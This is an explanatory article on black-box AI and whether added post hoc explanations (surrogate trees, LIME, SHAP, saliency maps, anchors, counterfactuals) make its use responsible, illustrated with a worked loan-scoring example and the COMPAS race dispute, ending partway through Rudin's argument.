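# Glass-box explanations added to black-box AI, and whether they make its use responsible

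## Black boxes, glass boxes and the case for adding explanations

In artificial intelligence, a black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. One common remedy is to keep the model and add an explanation, such as a list of the factors that most influenced a decision or a change that would have reversed it. Another is to build a model that people can understand in the first place. Computer scientists, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether adding explanations makes it responsible to use a black box, and some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary.

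### Two kinds of black box

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define black boxes as "systems that hide their internal logic to the user". Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates black-box functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that their owners keep secret.

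A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is one of the complicated models. Its developers choose the architecture, the learning procedure and the training text, but training sets the numerical values of its parameters. The philosopher Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that these values interact in such complex ways that someone who knew all of them could still hardly predict what a machine-learning system would do with a given input. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models, writes of modern language models on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team mainly aimed to explain the models' mechanisms in full. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its priorities have shifted substantially towards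 work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months.

COMPAS, a risk-scoring product that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its owner keeps the model secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but experts designed it from surveys, without a learning algorithm. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the model if its owner published it.

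What an explanation is supposed to do depends on whether a model is opaque because it is complicated or because it is secret. Outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but open model uses and can run experiments on it, while they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Publication would make COMPAS understandable but would do little to make a language model so. Secrecy also gives sellers a reason to make their models more complicated, as Rudin notes, because rivals could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

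Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output. A formula that a bank's statistician understands can therefore be opaque to the customer whose loan it decides.

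### Three things called a glass box

The obvious opposite of a black box is a glass box, and at least three different things go by that name.

The first is a readable model. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents a free Microsoft software package that separates "glassbox" models from techniques for explaining black boxes. Its glass boxes include linear models, lists of if-then rules, and the Explainable Boosting Machine, which in its basic form looks up one number for each feature of a case, adds the numbers and converts the sum into a prediction. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way, for models that learn their rules from data and that experts, at least, can inspect. Its example is a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which rates families from 1 to 20 for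 the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors turned into a probability, and auditors can read the weights. Rystrøm and colleagues add that a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for anyone to grasp, even though its form is readable.

The second is a black box supplied with explanations. Some marketing researchers claim that explanation techniques turn black-box models into glass-box models, and so give a firm the accuracy of deep learning together with a view of its reasons. Typically the technique fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one, and people inspect the simple model while the original network stays unchanged. Duell (2021), in *A Comparative Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, goes further and treats "glass-box" as roughly a synonym for explainable AI, the whole field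 that tries to make AI systems understandable. Duell's examples are the Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable model, and DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks that are not readable. Someone who buys a "glass-box" product could therefore be getting a readable model or a black box with explanations added.

The third is a set of visible checks around a system. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people write down explicit norms for what may go into a system and what may come out, and monitor both, while the model itself can stay closed.

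The term "glass box" has other uses. An article in Scientific American reserves it for systems whose algorithm, training data and model are all open to everyone. This openness addresses secrecy but doesn't make the systems less complex. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, uses the term for a proposed design in which experts write out a network of probabilities in advance. The system must draw its conclusions from that network, and a language model only translates to and from ordinary language.

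The phrase "glass box" is older than any of these. *The black box inside the glass box* (du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk, 1981) is about teaching programming to beginners, who need a simple, idealised picture of the computer and a way to watch selected parts of it at work. In the 1990s, designers of adaptive hypertext (help systems that rearrange themselves to suit the user) used the phrase for interfaces whose adaptations users could inspect and control. In both cases, the designers decided which workings the user would see and which would stay hidden.

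### Kinds of explanation

An add-on explanation, which the research literature calls a "post hoc explanation", is information that a separate procedure produces about an opaque model, usually after training. An inherently interpretable model is one whose builders have restricted its form so that people can read what it computes. What counts as readable varies with the subject. It may mean a handful of variables for a table of loan data, or a comparison with parts of known examples for photographs of birds. Zednik describes the first approach as solving the black box problem and the second as avoiding it. An add-on explanation and the decision it explains usually come from two computations, which can disagree, whereas an inherently interpretable model has only one.

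*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) examines hybrid models, which combine a readable part with a black-box part and use a gate to send each case to one or the other. One applicant to a bank could then get a decision that anybody can trace, while another applicant to the same bank gets one that nobody can. The paper treats this as a question of fairness, since the choice of which applicants get a readable decision may be arbitrary.

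Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, for example "recent missed payments count heavily against applicants". A local explanation covers a single prediction, for example "your two missed payments account for most of your low score", and can be right about one applicant but wrong about the next. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues sorts the field partly by scope. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2018), it has separate groups for methods that explain a model, methods that explain its outcomes, methods that inspect it, and methods that design transparent models from the start.

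A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model that can be queried. A model-specific method relies on the internal structure of one type of model, such as where a photo-captioning neural network directs its attention as it produces each word. Outsiders who can query a model but not open it are limited to model-agnostic methods. Those who cannot query it at all, as may be the case with COMPAS, have to rely on whatever explanations the owner chooses to release.

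### What responsible use involves

"Responsible use" is too vague to test, but asking who has to do what with the model makes it more definite. Zednik, using a scheme from earlier work by Tomsett and others, considers the people around a loan-scoring system: the employee who uses its output to help make decisions, the applicant, the engineers who built it and the officials who examine it. Their needs suggest four tasks.

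**Catching errors.** Whoever acts on an output has to notice when it is wrong in a particular case. The error may come from the model or from the data someone entered. Rudin calculates that if people get 1% of COMPAS survey entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one mistake.

A person affected by a decision must be able to contest it. According to Leonelli, this requires examining the reasoning that produced the decision, finding a specific point of disagreement, and basing the challenge on it.

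To repair a model, engineers have to find out why it fails. In one case that Rudin cites, researchers noticed that their neural network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" in the image, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs.

Somebody has to be accountable for the outcome of using AI. For public bodies, Rystrøm and colleagues list the candidates as the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it.

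One explanation will rarely serve all four. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. The applicant now has something to aim for, but an engineer looking for a flaw in the training data learns almost nothing from this explanation, and it doesn't identify who is responsible if the refusal was a mistake.

### The argument in five premises

The case for add-on explanations seldom appears in full. Written out, it needs five premises:

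1. **Need.** No readable model does the job as well as the black box.
2. **Truth.** The explanation is true of the model.
3. **Information.** The explanation gives people enough to foresee how the model will behave, beyond what the prediction already shows.
4. **Use.** People decide better with the explanation than without it.
5. **Responsibility.** Having such an explanation is what responsible use requires.

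It follows that people can use the black box responsibly once it is explained. The premises can fail in different ways. If the premise about need is false, even excellent explanations may be a poor substitute for a model that does not require them. A true explanation can be uninformative, and the loan officer can ignore or misread one that is informative. The argument uses the fifth premise to get from better decisions to responsible ones, and that premise is the only one of the five that no experiment could settle alone.

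Marketing literature about turning black boxes into glass boxes makes most of this argument, but leaves open how far explanations change what users do. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) offer a more careful defence in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They took explanations of opaque models, added up the effects given for each feature, and checked how well the sum predicted real outcomes. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guesswork. On average the black boxes scored 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per feature scored 0.900. The best of the predictors rebuilt from explanations scored 0.895. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that using the readable model means a real loss of accuracy, and that a black box with explanations shows nearly as much as the readable model would have.

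Those figures support the claim of need for these datasets and that type of readable model. They also support the claim about information, since the explanations evidently contain most of what a sum of separate effects can convey. They are only weak evidence about use. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features would score well and be useless in practice, and that a fidelity score cannot settle whether a system is auditable or contestable, or whether it offers recourse.

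Rudin is the most thorough opponent and rejects outright the claims that black boxes are needed and that added explanations are true to them. Rudin reports no high-stakes application that required a complete black box, and argues that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere. Rudin also doubts that explanations are informative, because many leave out too much to make sense of the model, and that people can use them well, because they could get the second model wrong too.

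Leonelli agrees with Rudin about the truth of added explanations but thinks the need for black boxes can no longer be denied in the case of language models: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes that exception. It is milder than Rudin on truth, accepting that add-on methods can succeed in principle but objecting that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee that they will.

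Critics dispute the fifth premise for different reasons. Leonelli thinks an add-on explanation is not enough for responsible use, because a person who disputes the explanation is disputing an approximation rather than the actual decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that responsible use may not require explaining the model's inner workings at all, because transparency is sometimes unattainable and society already governs opaque people and organisations through audits, contracts and monitoring.

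The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has in effect taken a position between them. Under the checklist that accompanies ICO's *Task 3*, an organisation with a black box should have considered which "supplementary interpretability tools" suit its case, weighed the risks of using the black box, and established that it has the capacity to use it responsibly. If its data are social or demographic, it should also have considered a more interpretable model.

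## How add-on explanations are computed

Most tools for explaining a black box fall into a few families, which differ in how much access to the model they need, what they return, and which question they help answer. A small example shows these differences well because a reader who knows the whole model can check every explanation by hand.

### A loan example

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features: whether they have a job, whether they have savings, and whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50, and its model computes:

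Score = 20 + 30·job + 10·savings + 20·job·savings − 25·default

The term with both job and savings in it is an interaction. Because of it, savings add 10 points for someone without a job and 30 points for someone with one. There are only eight possible kinds of applicant:

| Job | Savings | Past default | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 20 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 30 | refuse |
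| yes | no | no | 50 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 80 | approve |
| no | no | yes | −5 | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 5 | refuse |
| **yes** | **no** | **yes** | **25** | **refuse** |
| yes | yes | yes | 55 | approve |

Some methods compare an applicant with background data, a sample of other people. Here all eight kinds of applicant are equally common in the background data, so each feature is equally often 0 or 1, and the average score is 32.5. The applicant who wants an explanation, shown in bold, has a job, no savings and a past default. Their score of 25 is 7.5 points below average and 25 points short of a loan.

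Anyone can read this formula, so the model is not really a black box. The methods below treat it as one, and most of them work only by entering applicants' data and examining the model's outputs.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the outputs of a complicated one. A common choice is a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in a decision. To build one, an analyst runs the black box on many inputs and trains the tree to predict the recorded outputs instead of real-world outcomes.

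Craven and Shavlik describe an early method of this kind, called Trepan, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms have fewer examples to work with as a tree branches, so they often choose questions lower in the tree badly. Trepan avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and having the neural network label them. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. It also grows the tree first where the tree's answers differ from the network's on the most inputs.

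The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box. On four datasets, including ones on heart disease and votes in the US Congress, Craven and Shavlik's trees had fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9% using at most 15 questions. They were also more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data, though less accurate than the networks.

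For the loan model, the best tree with a single question approves anyone who has a job. It agrees with the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, a fidelity of 87.5%. It differs only on the kind of applicant in the example, whom it would approve. A tree that also uses defaults and savings reproduces all eight decisions. It refuses anyone without a job, approves anyone with a job and no default, and approves the rest only if they have savings.

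To build a surrogate tree, an analyst needs only the model's outputs for inputs the analyst chooses. The tree provides a global explanation in the form of simple rules that would make roughly the same decisions as the model. High fidelity means that the tree's decisions closely match the model's, but it doesn't show whether the model computes them in a similar way.

The same model can also yield different trees, because the made-up inputs are drawn at random. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) extracted ten trees for a model of diabetes risk and compared them in pairs, question by question. With 2,000 samples for each question, 52% of the corresponding questions were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. With an older extraction method, the figures were 22% and 25%.

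### LIME

A tree small enough to read may be a poor guide to a complicated model as a whole. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, tries only to imitate the model near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with the following steps:

1. Describe the input in units that people understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. The model itself may use quite different features.
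2. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words at random or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on each copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model, a weighted sum of the units, to the recorded outputs. Copies with more weight count for more, and only a limited number of units may appear in the sum.

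LIME returns the coefficients of that sum, which give the straight-line rule that best describes the model near the input being explained. It needs a score or probability from the model for every altered copy, and the user has to decide what the units are and how far "near" extends.

In the loan example, the fit can use all eight kinds of applicant, so it needs no sampling. Here D² is the number of features on which a person differs from the applicant. If the neighbourhood is very wide, all eight kinds count equally, and the fitted coefficients are +40 for a job, +20 for savings and −25 for a default. If it is very narrow, the coefficients approach +30, +30 and −25. At σ = 1, a person who differs on one feature has about 0.37 times the applicant's weight, and the coefficient for savings is +24.6.

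The coefficient for savings changes with the width of the neighbourhood because a straight-line rule cannot represent an interaction. Savings are worth 30 points for people with a job and 10 for people without one, so the fitted coefficient is an average of the two. A wide neighbourhood has equal numbers of people with and without jobs, which gives 20. A narrow one has almost only people with a job, like the applicant, which gives nearly 30.

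Limiting the number of features shown can make this difference visible. Suppose the bank shows applicants only the two most important features. At σ = 1 it would show the job and the default, because the default's coefficient of −25 is slightly larger in magnitude than the 24.6 for savings. At σ = 0.9 the coefficient for savings rises to about 25.5, and the bank would show the job and the savings. Whether the applicant hears about the default or the lack of savings would depend on a setting that neither the applicant nor the loan officer is likely to know about.

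The choice of units also limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of image patches can explain this, because the tone is in all of them.

LIME can nevertheless expose serious faults that are not apparent from a program's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME showed that its predictions depended partly on the words "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

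### SHAP

The wide LIME-style fit also gets the applicant's score wrong, because its formula gives 30 when the model gives 25. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) rules out this kind of mismatch. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived it from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

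SHAP starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each time, the expected score changes, and the feature just revealed gets the credit or the blame. Suppose the order is job, savings, default:

- Before anything is known, the expected score is 32.5.
- Among people with a job, it is 52.5, so the job gets +20.
- Among people with a job and no savings, it is 37.5, so the lack of savings gets −15.
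- With the default known as well, it is 25, so the default gets −12.5.

The numbers change if the features are added in a different order. If the lack of savings comes first, it lowers the expected score from 32.5 to 22.5 and gets only −10, because the calculation does not yet include the applicant's job, which would have made savings add more to the score. The job then raises the score from 22.5 to 37.5 and gets +15.

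SHAP averages over all possible orders. The job comes before savings in half of them, so the job gets the average of +20 and +15, and savings get the average of −15 and −10. The default is not part of any interaction and always gets −12.5. The SHAP values are therefore:

- job: +17.5
- savings: −12.5
- default: −12.5

They sum to −7.5, which is the applicant's 25 minus the average of 32.5.

The general formula for the value of feature i, when there are n features, is

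φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in expected score from adding i to S. For savings in the loan example, the formula gives ⅓·(−10) with nothing known beforehand, ⅙·(−15) with the job known, ⅙·(−10) with the default known and ⅓·(−15) with both known, for a total of −12.5.

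Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way to split a prediction into a sum of feature effects that has three properties. The effects must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must have an effect of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other features, its effect must not fall (consistency).

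The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based explanations. One option, the interventional version, fills in the unknown features with values from the background data, regardless of the known features. Another, the conditional version, uses values typical of people who share the known features. The two versions give the same result if the features are independent, as in the loan example.

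The interventional and conditional versions give different values if the features are related. Suppose half of all people have jobs, and 80% of people with a job have savings but only 20% of people without one do. The average score is then 35.5. For the same applicant and the same model, the interventional version gives the job +16 and savings −14, while the conditional version gives the job +25 and savings −23. Both give the default −12.5, and both sets of values sum correctly to −10.5. The conditional version treats having a job as evidence of having savings, so it gives the job credit for savings that the applicant does not have.

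SHAP also takes a lot of computation. The formula needs v(S) for every set of features, and there are eight sets for three features and more than a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond that. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample of the sets. It fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to reproduce the Shapley formula. It needs only the model's outputs and some background data. TreeSHAP computes the values exactly and quickly, but it works only for models made of decision trees and needs access to their structure.

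In every version, SHAP returns one number per feature and answers the question "how did this prediction come to differ from the average one?"

### Gradients and saliency maps

Engineers with access to a neural network's internals can compute a gradient instead, which is faster. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes very slightly. Training a neural network already requires computing gradients, so computing one for a single prediction takes little extra work.

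To apply this to the loan model, we have to pretend that its features can take in-between values, such as a savings level of 0.1. The gradient for the applicant is then +30 for the job, +30 for savings and −25 for the default. The LIME-style fit approaches these same numbers when its neighbourhood is very narrow, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) classes LIME as a variant of gradient explanations. The gradient has to be calculated from the score, because the yes-or-no decision changes only at the threshold and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

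For an image, the inputs are pixels, and the explanation can also be an image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the gradient of the score for a label, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. They dropped the plus and minus signs, kept the largest value across the colour channels, and displayed the result as a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. Because the map omits the signs, it doesn't show whether a bright pixel counts for the label or against it. In the loan example, a saliency map would show 30, 30 and 25, but not that the default works against the applicant.

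Simonyan and colleagues found that the bright areas often indicate where the object is. They combined the maps with a method for outlining objects by colour and entered a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained their network only on labels for whole images, without marked object locations.

Raw saliency maps tend to be noisy. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network, whose channels respond to larger patterns than single pixels. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to each channel and averages it over the image to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the results, and keeps only the positive values. This gives a coarse heatmap, which software can stretch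 over the original picture to show the regions that count towards the label.

A gradient can also miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input. It then multiplies the average for each feature by the difference between that feature's values in the input and the baseline. The results always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice this takes between 20 and 300 runs of the network.

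The user has to choose the baseline, and the loan example shows how much depends on it:

| Baseline | Its score | Job | Savings | Default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job, no savings, no default | 20 | +30 | 0 | −25 | +5 |
| Halfway on every feature | 32.5 | +17.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| Job, savings, no default | 80 | 0 | −30 | −25 | −55 |

The applicant's lack of savings accounts for none of the difference in outcome when the baseline applicant also has none, and for most of it when the baseline is an ideal applicant. All three rows are correct, since each compares the applicant with a different baseline.

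The middle row matches the SHAP values, but the two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it alone limits the output. Shapley averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

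### Anchors

The numbers that LIME and SHAP produce don't show which other cases they apply to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explanations in the form of if-then rules. An anchor is a set of facts about the input that is enough to fix the prediction almost regardless of everything else. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same prediction as for the original. This must be at least 95%, or another threshold the user chooses. A rule's coverage is the share of all altered inputs to which it applies, and between two rules that are precise enough, the one with more coverage is better.

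The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the refused applicant it goes as follows:

- The empty rule has a precision of 62.5%, since the model refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant.
- "Has a job" would lower the precision to 25%. "No savings" and "past default" would each raise it to 75%.
- "No savings and a past default" reaches 100%, and the search stops.

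The anchor is therefore "if an applicant has no savings and a past default, refuse", and it covers a quarter of the background data. The applicant's job isn't in the anchor, although it had the largest SHAP value, because it raised the score but not by enough to change the decision.

With more features, the search cannot check every combination, so it estimates precision from samples. It takes most of its samples for the conditions that are hardest to tell apart, and stops once it has identified the best one at the confidence level the user sets.

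The method needs only the model's decisions and a way to generate altered inputs. It returns a rule that identifies which features of a case were enough to settle the decision, along with the rule's precision and coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues found that for a model of loans from the website Lending Club, a credit score of 649 or lower was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For a model that predicts reoffending, one of these rules contained the conditions "male" and "black", and they concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

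### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. A refused applicant may find this more useful than knowing what led to the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. Such an explanation requires no knowledge of how the model works inside and no theory of what causes people to repay loans, since it is only about the model.

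In mathematical terms, the task is to find the smallest change v such that the model decides differently about x + v than about the original input x. For the loan applicant, it is enough to try each feature:

- Giving up the job would lower the score to −5, and the bank would still refuse.
- Having savings would raise the score to 55, and the bank would approve.
- Having no past default would raise the score to 50, and the bank would just approve.

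The applicant thus has two counterfactuals, each changing one feature. Having both savings and a clean record would give 80 points, but this is a bigger change than necessary.

The two counterfactuals are equally close if distance means the number of features that change. Any other measure of distance requires deciding how a default compares with a lack of savings, or how a year of age compares with $1,000 of income, and the model doesn't determine that. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend often giving people several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by which features they can change. An applicant can build up savings but cannot undo a default. But the second counterfactual would be more useful to someone whose credit record lists a default by mistake, because it shows that correcting the record would win the loan.

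An exhaustive search is impractical for models with many features. Günther and colleagues point out that real software uses shortcuts, which may find an input that changes the decision but is not the nearest such input. The bank might then advise an applicant to save more than the model requires.

The counterfactual procedure needs the model's decisions, and scores help guide the search. It returns one or more alternative inputs, each showing what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old whom a bank advises to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The counterfactual covers someone who is still 32 and has exactly $14,000, so it may not hold for the same person two years later.

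### Why the numbers differ

These are some of the numbers that the methods produced for the same applicant, next to what happens to the score if a single feature changes:

| | Job | Savings | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value | +17.5 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| LIME-style coefficient, wide neighbourhood | +40 | +20 | −25 |
| LIME-style coefficient, narrow neighbourhood | +30 | +30 | −25 |
| Change in score if only this feature changes | −30 | +30 | +25 |

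The two methods even give savings opposite signs. The SHAP value is negative because the applicant's lack of savings lowered the score, while the LIME-style coefficient is positive because having savings would raise it. A loan officer who saw "savings: −12.5" without an explanation of SHAP could easily think the bank penalises people for saving.

SHAP also rates savings and the default as equally important, at −12.5 each, although changing savings would move the score by 30 points and changing the default would move it by 25. This is because SHAP compares the applicant with the background population. Half of that population has a past default, so the applicant's default puts them only 12.5 points below the average, which is half of the 25. For savings, SHAP averages their value to people with and without a job, even though this applicant has a job. A counterfactual keeps the job fixed and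 compares the applicant with one specific alternative. Sarpong and Commey write of a similar case that the results "answer different comparison questions".

If the bank raised its approval threshold from 50 to 52, the SHAP values would stay the same, because they explain the score, which does not depend on the threshold. But clearing the default, which brings the applicant to 50, would no longer be enough to get the loan, while having savings still would.

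## Whether an explanation is true of the model

SHAP and the LIME-style fit gave the loan applicant's savings opposite signs, and anyone could confirm from the bank's formula that both were right. A real black box has no formula that people can read. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes a "ground-truth problem", which is that there is usually no definitive standard for checking an explanation. People therefore rely on indirect evidence, most often how well the explanation reproduces the model's outputs.

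### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model uses to compute its outputs. A surrogate with high fidelity matches those outputs, but is not necessarily faithful.

Suppose that in the bank's town, everyone with a job lives north of a river and everyone without one lives south of it. The bank's model does not use addresses. A surrogate tree based only on which side of the river an applicant lives on agrees with the model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant. Its fidelity is 87.5%, the same as that of the tree based on jobs. But if the bank used it to tell people they had been refused for living south of the river, the explanation would be false.

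More data from the same town would not help tell the two trees apart, because they give the same answer for every resident. A single query about an invented applicant would be enough, if someone can submit it to the bank's model. An applicant with a job, no default and a southern address would get a loan under the bank's model and the job tree but would be refused by the river tree.

SHAP values can be unfaithful too, even though they always add up to the right score. If we add the address to the applicant's record, the conditional version of SHAP gives +9.2 to the job and +9.2 to living in the north, because the two are equally good evidence about the score. Savings get −13.3 and the default −12.5, and the total is still −7.5, apart from rounding. The interventional version gives the address zero and the job +17.5, as before. An applicant who wants to know what the model used needs the interventional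 version.

### COMPAS and race

In 2016 ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a secret risk-scoring model that US courts use. Its reporters had the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the model. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that predicted whether each of 6,172 of these defendants had a low score or a medium or high one. The regression used their race, sex, age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether they reoffended within two years. With the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. For a man between 25 and 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend, the published coefficients imply an 18% chance of such a score if he is white and 26% if he is black.

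In the main story, ProPublica wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race". Rudin replies that a regression like this cannot show that COMPAS uses race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, just as the river tree imitates the bank. The company that sells COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), states in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that the assessment data do not include race.

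Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. They looked for defendants who should have the lowest possible score for their age, those with no known criminal history before their current arrest. According to the formula in the company's guide for practitioners, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve that fell steeply up to about the age of 33 and more gently after that. Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from everyone's score and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left, with and without race. Including race made little difference. With the best method, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506 on the general score and from 0.450 to 0.439 on the score for violent crime. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly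 on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

They are wrong that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, because its published table puts defendants into three age bands. But a version of their objection still holds. ProPublica's regression treats a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old alike, while in the reconstruction the 25-year-old's raw score is about 0.8 points higher from age alone. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so some of the effect of age that the bands miss could have shown up as an effect of race, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

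The reconstruction is no more certain. Rudin and colleagues write that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses, and the company's replies have already changed their analysis. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company called the formula in its guide an informal description. They took this to mean that age may indeed enter the score along a curve. The company also told them that the score counts arrests, while they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer.

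Even the number of inputs is disputed. The figure of more than 130 factors counts the whole questionnaire, while equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* puts the number of inputs to the risk assessment at six. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the questions, which the formula first combines into a few subscales. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 23% of violence scores would be based on at least one mistake, compared with more than half if all 130 factors were used.

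Some of ProPublica's findings about COMPAS only compare scores with outcomes, so they do not depend on any explanation of how the model works. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received medium or high scores. People still disagree about whether this difference makes the scores unfair. According to CJI, a criminal justice institute, the researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel found no evidence of predictive bias by race in the same data.

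A list of inputs that omits race would not settle whether COMPAS is fair, because the questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers may well differ by race. The evidence supports neither the claim that COMPAS uses race nor the claim that race makes no difference to its scores. Rudin and colleagues mention a more cautious approach by Fisher and others, who considered all the models that closely imitate COMPAS and looked for the ones that depend on race the most and the least. That range of possible dependence on race is about as much as an outsider with only the outputs can defend.

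### Why Rudin thinks explanations must be wrong

COMPAS is one case. Rudin also has a general argument against explaining black boxes, which goes roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would equal the model, and people could use the explanation instead.
2. An explanation of a black box that people really need must therefore be wrong about some inputs.
3. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
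4. The user cannot know whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones.
5. The user can therefore trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

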